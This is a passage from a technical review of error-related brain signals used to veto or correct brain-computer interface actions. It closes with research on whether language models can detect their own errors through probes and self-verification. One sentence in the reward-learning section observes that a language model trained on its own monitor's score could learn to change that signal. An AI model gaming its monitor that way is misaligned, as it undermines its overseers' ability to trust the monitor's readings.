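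Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi (2010), in *The Utility Metric*, proposed measuring a BCI by the benefit it delivers over time, accounting for both the decoder and how users correct mistakes. For a speller, utility is the average progress per selection times the information in a letter, divided by the time a selection takes. If the monitor adds no time, the ratio of utility with and without the veto is the ratio of the two progress formulas. Their simulations showed that utility predicts a BCI's performance better than the more common information transfer rate.

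### Online tests with spellers

The first online test in a P300 speller gave weak results. Dal Seno and colleagues recruited three people, one of whom could not concentrate well, probably because of a fault in the screen's brightness. The other two spelled words of their own choosing while the error monitor cancelled letters. The speller flashed the letters fewer times than usual so that it would make many mistakes, and about 68% of its selections were correct for each person.

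For the first person, the speller made 74 correct selections and 35 wrong ones. The monitor cancelled 23 of each, so the net progress was 39 steps with the veto (51 − 12), the same as it would have been without it (74 − 35). For the second person, the monitor cancelled 38 wrong selections and 46 correct ones, which reduced the net progress from 72 steps to 64. These counts give utility ratios of 1.00 and 0.89, close to the published 1.0011 and 0.8733.

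The monitor flagged 66% of the first person's errors and only 31% of the correct selections, but it was not accurate enough for the veto to help. Dal Seno and colleagues had not adjusted its threshold to favour either kind of mistake, and they suggested choosing the threshold that maximises utility for each user. They also concluded that error detection needs to be more accurate than letter detection, which is the condition derived above.

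Schmidt and colleagues had a better decoder and limited its false alarms from the start. They recruited twelve people and excluded one who could not control the speller. The remaining eleven copied text and corrected every mistake over nine online blocks. Some blocks had no veto, and in the others the veto used a decoder trained either on the faster calibration task or on the speller. The decoder trained on the speller was right more often (89.1%) than the speller itself (about 79%), so the veto should have saved time.

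With that decoder, the veto made most people spell faster. The average increase was 49.0%, which is roughly the mean of each person's percentage improvement and was raised considerably by a few people. The group's mean speed rose by about a third, from 1.7 to 2.2 characters per minute, and the median improvement was also about a third. The four people with the least accurate selections roughly doubled their speed or did better, and one of them went from 0.9 to 2.4 characters per minute. Two people became slower. For one, the speller was already fairly accurate and the false-alarm rate approached 10%, while the other had the least accurate detector in the group. With the decoder trained on the calibration task, the mean speed was only 1.8 characters per minute, not significantly different from spelling without a veto.

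These results also test the break-even formula. Schmidt and colleagues fitted lines to the speeds at different selection accuracies and found that the decoder trained on the speller helped when accuracy was below 95%, and the other decoder when it was below 90%. The hit rates estimated earlier from the decoders' AUROCs were 57% and 31% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, for which the formula gives break-even points of 92% and 86%. The observed values are slightly higher, as expected in a speller where deleting a letter takes two selections.

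The size of the improvement depends partly on how the experiment was set up. Schmidt and colleagues chose the number of times each symbol appeared so that selection accuracy would be just above 70%. This suits a speller with a veto, but without one, a designer would probably show the symbols more often to make selections more reliable, though slower. A fairer comparison would use the best setting for each version. Schmidt and colleagues proposed using simulation to optimise the number of repetitions and the monitor's threshold together. Everyone also completed the conditions in the same order, so practice could have favoured the later blocks, but selection accuracy did not differ between conditions, which suggests that practice contributed little.

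### Who benefits

People with severe paralysis have the most to gain from a better speller, but few experiments have included them. *Online use of error-related potentials in healthy users* (Spüler, Bensch and colleagues, 2012) tested a P300 speller with six people who had motor impairments, five with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and one with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, error correction increased the information transfer rate by 0.37 bits per selection in this group, compared with 0.73 in eight able-bodied people of similar age and 0.44 in nine younger people. The groups were small, so these differences may not mean much. The participants with ALS had error responses similar to those of healthy people.

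An earlier report by Spüler, which Schmidt and colleagues cite, covers four patients. The decoder classified their responses with 71% accuracy, and correction raised their bit rate by 35.6%, compared with 29.5% for twelve healthy users.

Other disabilities may make the signal harder to detect. *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury* compares people with such injuries to able-bodied people of the same age and sex. The injured group had a poorer signal-to-noise ratio, so the researchers predict that correction would be less effective for this group, although they did not test it online.

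Schmidt and colleagues and Spüler and colleagues both found that people with less accurate spellers gained more. The break-even formula predicts this if the monitor is equally good for everyone. But Daligault, Perrin and colleagues (2012), in *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Online Error Correction during P300-Based Spelling*, found that among 16 healthy people, those whose spelling was already more accurate gained more from automatic correction and had slightly fewer false alarms.

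The findings are compatible if monitors work better for some users than for others. Someone who pays close attention may produce both a clearer P300, which improves letter selection, and a clearer error response. For one hypothetical user, p is 0.70, the hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 15%, so a veto raises progress from 0.40 to 0.445. For another, p is 0.85, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 3%, so a veto raises progress from 0.70 to about 0.79. The second user gains about twice as much, despite having fewer errors to correct.

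The form of correction probably contributed too. Daligault and colleagues had the program replace a rejected letter with its second choice, which gave a higher bit rate than asking the user to spell the letter again. The benefit of substitution depends on how often the second choice is right. Because the same decoder ranks all the letters, people whose first choices are usually right may also get better second choices. Spelling accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether correction will help a particular user. It makes more sense to measure p, h and f for that person and calculate the result.

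Some participants in this experiment preferred the speller without correction because they did not notice any benefit, even though the decoder detected their errors well. The time saved over a whole sentence is much harder to notice than a false alarm, which deletes a correct letter while the user watches.

### Undoing steps controlled by imagined movement

Someone who steers a cursor by imagining a movement has to concentrate on that movement while watching the cursor. Ferrez and Millán, in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interaction*, tested whether the error response still appears when people do both. Six people without BCI experience imagined moving a hand or a foot while a cursor moved in steps towards a target, about one every two seconds. Regardless of their brain activity, 20% of the steps went the wrong way.

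In offline analysis, the decoder recognised 76.2% of the errors and 81.8% of the correct steps, and another decoder identified the imagined movement 73.1% of the time. Ferrez and Millán calculated from these figures that error detection would raise the bit rate by an average of 124%.

They then tested correction online with two people. When the decoder detected an error, the program moved the cursor back to its previous position. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the decoder recognised error responses with 80% accuracy, that the rate of wrong movements fell from about 30% to less than 9%, and that the information transfer rate tripled.

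The correction was probably less useful than these figures make it look. Suppose that 70% of the steps are correct, and that the monitor correctly classifies 80% of the correct steps and 80% of the wrong ones. Of 100 steps, the program keeps 56 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 10% of the remaining steps are wrong, close to the reported figure. But it also undoes 14 correct steps, so net progress towards the target rises only from 40 steps to 50, or by 25%.

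The information transfer rate rises much more because of how it treats reliability. A choice between two options carries 1 bit if it is always right and none if it is right half the time. At an accuracy of 70% it carries only 0.12 bits. After error correction, 62% of steps remain, and at an accuracy of about 90% each carries 0.54 bits. The average over all steps is therefore 0.34 bits, nearly three times the original rate. An ideal code could in principle use all this information, but a person who moves a cursor one step at a time and corrects mistakes with the same interface cannot. The offline results show the same gap, with a calculated increase of 124% in bit rate but an increase of only about 16% in net progress. This is a good reason to prefer utility as a measure.

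Kreilinger and colleagues (2009) tried online correction on a similar task with 13 healthy people, and Chavarriaga and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 70% to 80%. The improvement is smaller than in the test with two people, but it is probably a better indication of what a new user could expect because the group was larger. Like the error rate in that test, the accuracy figure does not account for the time lost when the program undoes a correct movement.

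Simulations have also given encouraging results. Artusi and colleagues (2011) recorded six people who imagined bending an arm either slowly or quickly, and calculated that discarding every trial flagged as an error, 20% of the total, would have cut the error rate from 26% to 14%. Such a simulation leaves out the user's reaction to the corrections. Ferrez and Millán warned that rejecting commands automatically gives users more to process, increases their workload and may slow them down considerably. Chavarriaga and colleagues point out that many studies used simulated commands to keep the error rate constant, and that only further online tests could establish how well correction works in BCIs controlled by imagined movement.

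In *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020) still considered the combination poorly tested, more than a decade after the online test with two people. They asked ten people, including one intended user of such systems, to type with a speller that moves a cursor left or right between letters. Without the participants' knowledge, the program replayed commands recorded in other sessions, with an error rate of about 20%. For half of the test, an on-screen bar showed how the program was interpreting the imagined movement. This could have warned people of an error before it happened and weakened their response, but the bar made no significant difference. The decoder classified 74% of the responses correctly with the bar and 78% without it.

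Both figures are well above chance, and Bevilacqua and colleagues take them as support for error correction in this kind of speller. But when commands are right 80% of the time, a monitor must be more than 80% accurate to help. If 74% and 78% are plain accuracies, a veto would have slowed these users down on average. It might still help when control through imagined movement becomes less reliable, as it often does, if the error response remains detectable. Bevilacqua and colleagues recommend keeping a backspace as a last resort.

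### Switching a robot's choice

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that used the error potential as the only channel from a person to a robot. The person sat half a metre from Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, and watched it choose between two objects. A light showed the person which object was correct. Baxter chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and first moved its arm sideways to reveal its choice. A switch under the arm marked when the movement began. The system then recorded 800 milliseconds of EEG and took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify it. If it found an error potential, Baxter displayed an embarrassed face and reached for the other object.

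The participants had no training, and the decoder learned from only 50 trials per person. Five people tried the system with live control, but the analysis excludes one who had been meditating during the task. Decoders later trained on each person's complete session averaged 64% accuracy. With two options, Baxter ends up choosing correctly whenever the decoder is right, so its success rate would also be 64%. This is slightly worse than the 70% it achieved without any help.

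Live performance was lower still, because the decoder had fewer trials to learn from. Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017), in *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, describe that live performance as around chance. When they recorded people watching videos of robots, their decoders often distinguished successful actions from failures only slightly better than chance. They concluded that practical use would require either better scalp recordings and analysis or electrodes inside the skull.

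Salazar-Gomez and colleagues set the decoder's threshold to weight missed errors more heavily than false alarms, because a robot's mistake could spoil a manufacturing process or injure someone. If a wrong choice is much more harmful than an unnecessary switch, a monitor can be worthwhile even when it lowers overall accuracy. In their sorting task, however, an unnecessary switch also made the robot pick the wrong object, so the two mistakes were about equally bad. A monitor that stopped the arm and waited for instructions would fit this reasoning better.

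The most promising result came from participants' responses to the monitor's own mistakes. When Baxter switched away from the right object, or failed to switch away from the wrong one, participants produced a second error response, which was on average about twice as large as the first and varied less in shape between people. In offline analysis, decoders classified these secondary responses with 74% accuracy overall, and 87% when Baxter had started with the right object. If accuracy were also 74% in live use, letting the robot switch once more would leave it with the right object in about 74% of trials, compared with 70% for the robot alone.

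Cruz developed a similar double check in a doctoral thesis. After the first error potential, the program corrects the selection automatically, and a second error potential indicates that the correction was wrong. Cruz tested it online as well as offline and reports significant increases in accuracy and information transfer rate.

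## Continuous correction, implanted electrodes and learning from errors

A speller shows its chosen letter at a known moment, so the error decoder only has to examine the EEG that follows. Someone steering a robot arm or a cursor may notice a mistake at any time, so the decoder has to check a window that slides along the recording. Researchers call this asynchronous decoding.

Each new position of the window can produce a false alarm. A window that moves forward every 18 milliseconds produces about 110 scores in two seconds. If these scores were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in two seconds would be 67%. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but it still grows with time.

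*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) describes what the researchers believe was the first online test of this method. Fifteen people moved a robot arm towards one of two targets by sliding their right hand across a table under a motion sensor. On 30% of trials the arm stopped unexpectedly and rose by 5 centimetres. If the decoder then detected an error response, the arm came back down and the person regained control. To count as a detection, two consecutive windows had to exceed a threshold that the researchers set separately for each person.

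The decoder detected the error in 70.0% of error trials and raised a false alarm in 13.2% of correct ones. A correct trial lasted about two seconds, so if false alarms occur at a constant rate, there is one about every 14 seconds. By comparison, a speller that makes four selections a minute and cancels 5% of the correct ones raises a false alarm about every five minutes.

The criterion for a hit was somewhat lenient, because any detection between the error and the end of the trial counted as one. At the same false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce a detection in nearly 30% of five-second periods. But every participant's detections clustered within a second of the error, so chance probably accounts for few of them.

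The test was also easier than real use in other ways. People steered with their hand, the errors were abrupt, and the researchers hid false alarms from participants to avoid interrupting the experiment. Lopes-Dias and colleagues suggest that showing the false alarms might help people adapt. The method is also slow to correct a movement. They trained their classifier on EEG from 300 to 750 milliseconds after the error, so a cursor could move the wrong way for most of a second before the program intervened.

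### Detecting wrong selections with implanted electrodes

Electrical signals from the cortex weaken and spread out as they pass through the skull, as *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control* explains. Electrodes inside the skull avoid this problem but require surgery. Some people with paralysis already have small electrode arrays in the motor cortex, which they use to control a cursor or a robot arm. If these arrays also picked up a response to errors, a monitor would need no additional implant.

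*Detection of Error Related Neuronal Responses Recorded by Electrocorticography in Humans* (Milekovic, Ball and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes execution errors, in which the movement noticeably differs from the intended one, from outcome errors, in which the person fails to reach the goal. Outcome errors are easier to handle because a selection gives the decoder an event to work from.

Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2017), in *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors*, looked for neural signals of outcome errors in two macaques. The monkeys moved a cursor over a keyboard-like grid by brain activity alone and selected a square by holding the cursor on it. About 80% of selections were correct. A linear classifier distinguished wrong selections from correct ones with about 84% accuracy at the moment of selection and about 96% accuracy roughly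 400 milliseconds later.

This trade-off between speed and accuracy suggested two kinds of correction. The program could wait 400 milliseconds and then undo a selection flagged as wrong. Or it could use the earlier, less accurate prediction to prevent the selection, by requiring the monkey to hold the cursor in place for another 50 milliseconds, which gave it time to leave a wrong square. A false alarm before the selection caused only a short delay, whereas one after the selection would delete a correct choice.

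In online tests, prevention raised the bit rate by 24% in one monkey and 23% in the other, and undoing raised it by 20% and 32%. The study's bit rate counts correct selections minus wrong ones, so the progress formula for a veto applies. At a selection accuracy of 80%, a detector that is right 96% of the time should produce a gain of about 27%, close to what Even-Chen and colleagues observed. However, they gave the version without a monitor the same 400-millisecond pause. A user who would otherwise move straight on to the next key would gain less from undoing, perhaps nothing.

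They had also chosen a weaker cursor decoder to produce more errors. With a state-of-the-art decoder, which they tested in one monkey, prevention raised the bit rate by 8% on a grid of 36 squares and by 18% on a harder grid of 49.

The researchers tested whether the classifier was detecting the monkey's recognition of an error or something that merely accompanied it. Accuracy did not change when they rewarded every trial or removed the sounds that followed a selection. It fell by 5 percentage points, to 92%, when they removed a colour change that marked the correct target. A classifier that used only the movements of the cursor and hand was less than 80% accurate. These controls exclude the simplest alternatives, but the researchers acknowledge that the signal could partly reflect the monkey's intention to move towards the right square after noticing a mistake. They could decode which of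 four directions the correct target lay in with 68% and 76% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This information could help the program choose a replacement.

The signal also exists in people. *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues, 2018) analysed recordings from two participants who had selected targets and typed with a cursor. The decoder detected 70 to 85% of the errors and misclassified only 0 to 3% of the successes. By the break-even rule for spellers, a veto with even the worst of these figures would save time up to a selection accuracy of about 96%. The decoder performed considerably better than most scalp decoders, but the analysis was offline, so it does not show how users would react to the corrections.

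A similar signal may help people who use a BCI to speak. In *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (2025), Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues describe recordings from the speech motor cortex during use of a prosthesis that turns attempted speech into text. They could identify the prosthesis's errors from the brain's response to the displayed words, with up to 86% accuracy. Errors of sound and meaning also produced different patterns, which a program might use to decide which alternative words to try. But 86% is the best result, and an automatic veto would save time only if the prosthesis itself was less accurate than that.

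Other brain areas could also provide an error signal, but not always quickly enough. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that used electrodes in the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, to correct choices between two options. The decoder used half a second of data recorded about a second after the error. That may be soon enough to reverse a choice, but Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues think it is probably too late to correct a continuous movement.

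### Stopping a movement that goes the wrong way

In *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023) tried to detect execution errors during the movement. Two macaques controlled virtual fingers through electrodes in the motor cortex. The researchers defined an error as 200 milliseconds of consistent movement away from the target. They trained separate detectors for bending and straightening each group of fingers, which prevented a detector from succeeding just by recognising the direction of movement.

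Only one monkey was available for the online test, which took place on two days. When the detector flagged an error, the program stopped the fingers for about 200 milliseconds and then suspended correction for another 400, so that repeated flags could not freeze the fingers. On average, the detectors caught 28.1% of the erroneous segments, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. Individual detectors caught from about 6% to 57%.

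Even with this low hit rate, error detection reduced the time one group of fingers spent drifting in and out of its target before settling, by 30% on the first day and 23% on the second. The total time to reach the targets did not fall significantly. Most erroneous movements happened inside the target, where stopping is useful whether or not the monkey has perceived an error. The offline results suggest that the detectors did more than recognise a wish to stop, since those trained and tested outside the target found 58% of errors, compared with 34% for those trained and tested inside it.

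### Slowing the cursor before an error develops

Gontier and colleagues extended this approach to four people with spinal cord injuries and electrode arrays in the motor cortex. The participants had to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight surrounding targets. As in the monkey study, an error meant that the cursor was moving away from the target. The researchers knew the target's position during training, but the finished classifier used only brain activity, since the user's intended target is unknown in everyday use.

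Instead of stopping the cursor after a flag, the program reduced its speed to 30% of the decoded value. Users could therefore still see the effect of their commands and correct them. The consequences are easy to work out for a cursor that moves at constant speed, towards the target for a share p of the time and away from it for the rest. If a flag multiplies the speed by g, average progress changes by

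(1 − g)[h(1 − p) − fp]

where h and f are now the shares of wrong and correct movement that the monitor flags. The expression in square brackets is the net benefit of a veto. A full stop (g = 0) delivers all of it, damping to 30% delivers 70% of it, and reversing the movement (g = −1) doubles it. Damping therefore requires the same balance of hits and false alarms as stopping, but a poor monitor does less harm.

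To detect errors sooner, Gontier and colleagues also labelled the 200 milliseconds before each error as erroneous when training the classifier. This significantly shortened the detection delay in all four participants without significantly changing accuracy. They report that brain activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away from the target.

They suggest that participants may have anticipated the error, perhaps because they could see that the path was slightly off before the distance began to increase. As evidence, they note that activity before an error resembled activity during one. In three of the four participants, the main patterns of activity in the two periods overlapped about as much as they did when the data were divided at random. Activity before errors also contained less information about the target's direction than activity during correct control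 did.

A simpler explanation is that a spontaneous change in brain activity causes the wrong movement. The program that moves the cursor decodes the same activity that the classifier examines, so a change in that activity should often come before an error. If the user's activity briefly becomes harder to decode, the cursor may go astray a moment later, and the activity may still look similar while the error continues. Gontier and colleagues consider such a spontaneous change, but the similarity between activity before and during the error does not rule it out. Either kind of signal could trigger damping, but a change that caused the error would be a fault in the command itself rather than the user's own judgement that an error was coming.

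### Is the classifier reading direction or error?

In most sessions the cursor tended to go wrong in one direction, and that direction changed from day to day. A classifier could therefore have performed well by flagging, for example, every movement towards the lower left, without detecting any sign of error in the brain.

Gontier and colleagues tested this in three ways. They trained the classifier on seven of the eight target positions and tested it on the remaining one, with similar results. They then examined its decisions for each direction of movement. It detected some errors and passed some correct movements in every direction, including the biased one. A classifier using direction alone would have flagged nearly everything in the biased direction, including correct movements. Finally, they checked whether the classifier did better in sessions where errors were concentrated in fewer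 directions, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.208).

The second test is the most convincing because it shows that the classifier used something besides direction, though direction may also have contributed. The third is weaker because classification tended to be better in more biased sessions, although this trend was not significant. Comparing the classifier with one that used only the cursor's movement, as Even-Chen and colleagues did with their monkeys, would better show how much the brain activity adds.

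### Uneven gains and transfer to other tasks

Three of the participants tried damping online, in sets of 40 trials that alternated with sets without it. In earlier sessions without damping, C2 had completed only 37% of trials successfully, compared with about 93% for P2 and almost 99% for P4. The table shows which measures improved significantly with damping.

| Measure | C2 | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
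| Success rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successful trials per second | Yes | Yes | No |
| Path length | No | Yes | No |
| Angular error | No | Yes | No |
| Distance from the ideal path | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported difficulty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

P4 had little room to improve on the first two measures. C2 completed more trials but did not steer noticeably straighter, which Gontier and colleagues attribute to poor signals from one of the arrays. Each comparison rests on only four to seven sessions. But 11 of the 18 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one, so damping probably had some effect. The difficulty ratings are weaker evidence because participants, although not told about the damping, could see that the cursor behaved differently.

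A slower cursor is often easier to control, so some of the benefit might come from lower speed rather than from detecting errors. Gontier and colleagues think this unlikely, because damping often did not reduce the average speed significantly. Slowing the cursor equally often but at random moments would settle the question.

They also tested whether a classifier trained on the simple cursor task worked in other tasks. P2 used it in a game that required picking up a target, dragging it to the centre and releasing it. Successful trials per second increased and the task felt easier to P2, although the success rate did not improve significantly. P4 used it in tasks from the Cybathlon, a competition for users of assistive technology. In one task, P4 held a cup still under an ice dispenser with a virtual robot arm, and damping shortened the time needed. Damping did not significantly change the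 score for the whole race, which also included steering a wheelchair and opening a lock. These results suggest that the classifier transfers between tasks, though each comes from a single person.

Transfer between days is more difficult. Both the classifier and the cursor decoder needed recalibration at the start of every day. The full procedure took three sets of 40 trials: one in which participants imagined following an automatic cursor, one with assisted control, and one with normal control to collect examples of errors. In the monkey study by Even-Chen and colleagues, by contrast, detectors trained on about 2,000 trials from previous days worked well without daily retraining. A larger training set might therefore reduce recalibration for human users too, if their recordings are similarly stable. P2's arrays were still useful nearly ten years after he received them.

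### Using the error response as a reward

An error signal can change what the machine does next time, as well as correct an action. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used scalp EEG to teach a device where to go. Twelve people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm move step by step between a few positions. The person knew which position was the target, but the device was not given this information and started by moving at random. After each move, the decoder gave the device a reward of −1 if it detected an error response and +1 if it did not.

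The device learned through Q-learning, a method that keeps a value for every possible move from every position. After each move it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the old position, a the move, r the reward and s′ the new position. The maximum is the value of the best move available from s′. The discount factor γ, which was 0.4, determines the weight given to later rewards. The learning rate α was 0.1, so a single reward changed a value only slightly. If all values start at zero, the first move's value becomes +0.1 or −0.1. The device gradually came to favour the moves with the highest values, but still chose a random move 20% of the time.

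The decoder's average accuracy was 73.8%, 72.5% and 74.3% in the three experiments. The devices reached the target an average of 12 or 13 times within 100 moves, compared with about 2 times with random movement. By the end of a run, the cursor needed about 1.2 times the minimum number of moves, and the robot arms needed about twice the minimum.

A veto acts on each judgement individually, so every false alarm cancels a correct action, whereas a learning device can combine many judgements of the same move. If each judgement is independently right 74% of the time, a majority of five is right 89% of the time, and a majority of nine 94%. The average reward is 1 − 2f for a correct move and 1 − 2h for a wrong one, where f is the decoder's false-alarm rate and h is its hit rate. Correct moves therefore earn more whenever h is greater than f, which means the decoder is better than chance. A veto,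 by contrast, would save time on a device that is right 90% of the time only if h were more than nine times f.

Repetition removes only mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next. If the user never notices a particular kind of error, the device will receive the wrong reward every time and learn the wrong move. The device also makes many mistakes while it learns. The tasks had at most 13 positions and four moves, and Iturrate and colleagues acknowledge that simple Q-learning may not scale to more complex tasks.

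The researchers also checked whether the decoder was reading the direction of the move. Among moves that people judged the same way, it could not distinguish directions better than chance. In the robot experiments, they trained the decoder only with targets at the top and bottom, yet the devices learned to reach targets on the left and right about equally well. The decoder therefore appears to have read the person's evaluation of the move. The device could change that evaluation only by moving differently, whereas a language model trained on its own monitor's score could learn to change the signal.

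### Training people to notice smaller errors

The user can also learn from error signals. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, tested whether feedback about their own error responses helps people notice small mistakes. Thirty-two volunteers steered a cursor with a joystick on five consecutive days. On half the trials, the program rotated the cursor's path by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees partway through the movement. The error positivity, the later wave associated with awareness of an error, was larger for 3- and 6-degree rotations that people noticed than for those they missed.

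Half of the volunteers reported after each trial whether they had noticed a rotation and were then told whether they were right. For the other half, a decoder searched the EEG for an error response during the movement. They saw a green circle if the decoder found an error response to a rotated path or none to an unrotated one, and a red cross otherwise. This group also took a separate test each day, without feedback, in which they reported what they had noticed.

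At 3 degrees, accuracy rose from 31% on the first day to 53% on the last in the group with EEG feedback, and fell from 50% to 37% in the group without it. The difference in trend was significant, but the difference on the last day was not quite significant (p = 0.0575). At 6 degrees, accuracy rose from 72% to 90% with EEG feedback and from 69% to 77% without it. Here the last-day difference was significant, but the difference in trend was not.

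Contrary to Liu and colleagues' prediction, EEG feedback did not produce a larger error positivity than ordinary training. The wave grew over the five days in the EEG group at both sizes of rotation, but at 6 degrees it grew about as much in the ordinary-training group. It is therefore unclear whether people improved because they learned to strengthen the response. The EEG group also received feedback sooner and did not have to report a judgement during training. The researchers recommend that future work include a control group with sham feedback, unrelated to their brain activity, which would separate these explanations.

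Another weakness of the 3-degree result is that the EEG group started well below the other group and so had more room to improve. Accuracy on rotated trials is also a hit rate, which would rise if people merely became more willing to report a rotation. Comparing d′, which accounts for false alarms, would show whether they had become better at telling rotated paths from straight ones. If they had, the same training might help a BCI monitor detect small errors that its user would otherwise miss.

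## Whether language models carry an error signal of their own

A language model working alone has no user to judge its answers, so it would have to detect its errors itself. Theories of human confidence help explain when a system can recognise its own mistakes.

### Why a single signal cannot reveal an error

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who has to say whether something on a screen is moving left or right. In their first-order model, the person has one noisy internal value, X, and says "right" if it is positive and "left" if it is negative. The same value determines the person's confidence, meaning the probability that the choice is correct. Suppose that X equals +1 for rightward movement or −1 for leftward movement, plus random noise with variance σ², and that both directions are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives

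P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²))

With σ = 1 and X = 0.3, the person says "right" with a confidence of 0.65. If X were negative, "left" would be more likely, and the person would have said "left" instead. Confidence in the chosen direction therefore never falls below 0.5, so the person can be unsure but cannot conclude that the other answer was better.

This changes if more evidence arrives after the choice. If a second, equally noisy sample is −0.9, taking both samples into account lowers the probability of "right" from 0.65 to 0.23, and the person realises that "right" was probably a mistake. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model.

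In their more general second-order model, the choice depends on one value, X_act, and the confidence on another, X_conf. The person judges the choice without access to X_act, using X_conf and the action itself to estimate how likely the action is to be right, as they would when judging someone else's choice. This estimate depends on how noisy X_conf is and on the correlation between the two values. If both are equally noisy and 84% of choices are right, the model implies that the person would recognise 57% of errors if the noise in the two values were independent, and 34% if it had a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the person would recognise none, because the two values would be identical.

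Kumaran and colleagues treat token log-probability as a language model's version of X_act. A low log-probability can mark an answer as unreliable, but it cannot show that another answer is better. Greedy decoding complicates this argument because picking the most probable token at each step does not guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, for a total of 0.20. Another has tokens with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, for a total of 0.36, but greedy decoding never reaches it because its first token is less probable. A model could therefore improve on some of its answers without any second-order signal.

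### Early research on self-knowledge in models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models their own answers and asked whether each answer was true. They used the probability the model gave to "True", called P(True), as its confidence. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. But models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

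Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. It might only have measured how hard a question is for any model, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that P(IK) reflects some self-knowledge as well as general difficulty.

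Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied hidden states in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small neural network on the hidden states of two models as the models processed true and false statements, then tested it on a topic it had not been trained on. Kumaran and colleagues put the network's accuracy at 60 to 80%.

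In a longer answer, researchers must choose which words to check for an error signal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the words that determine whether an answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For the model Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at these words but only 0.71 at the last word of the response. The best measure based on the model's output scores reached 0.75. Orgad and colleagues also found cases where the right answer could be identified from the hidden states although the model usually gave a wrong one.

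Some information about errors is available even before the model starts to answer. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used hidden states from that point to predict whether the model was likely to give false information, with an average accuracy of 84%. A signal this early cannot evaluate the answer, which does not exist yet.

Researchers have since become more cautious about calling such signals knowledge of the truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), for example, argues that these signals depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. In 2026, research has also gone beyond whether hidden states contain information about errors. Researchers can test which information the model uses by changing hidden states and observing the effect. They have also begun to separate signals about whether an answer is true from signals about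 whether the model will stand by it.

### Answer, verify, correct

Kumaran and colleagues tested self-evaluation in three steps. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, first answered 7,227 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and chose one of ten levels of confidence for each answer. The researchers told it not to reason or explain, so most answers were one to three tokens long. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question and its answer and asked it to reply "Y" if the answer was correct or "N" if not. In a third, they also included this verdict and asked for the correct answer. They used greedy decoding throughout, so the model could not improve its answers by drawing another random sample.

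The verdicts distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with a d′ of 1.67, but they were strongly biased towards "Y". The model confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Used as a monitor, the verdict would catch about 32% of errors and wrongly flag about 2% of correct answers. Roughly five in six of its flags would be justified.

The verdict also had a large effect on whether the model changed its answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had called wrong, compared with 27% of those it had called correct. In both groups, about a third of the changes produced the right answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Part of this small gain could come from how another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, since the second answers were often longer and more discursive.

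Stated confidence predicted the verdict much better than log-probability did. Log-probability alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.83. Among wrong answers, log-probability was close to chance, while stated confidence still had an AUROC above 0.70. A second-order account predicts this result, because something other than the probability of the wording must be helping to determine the verdict.

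### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

Kumaran and colleagues looked for this second signal by training probes on hidden states at the line break after the answer in the verification prompt. The instruction to check the answer comes later, so the hidden state there cannot reflect it. At layer 30 of 62, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.986.

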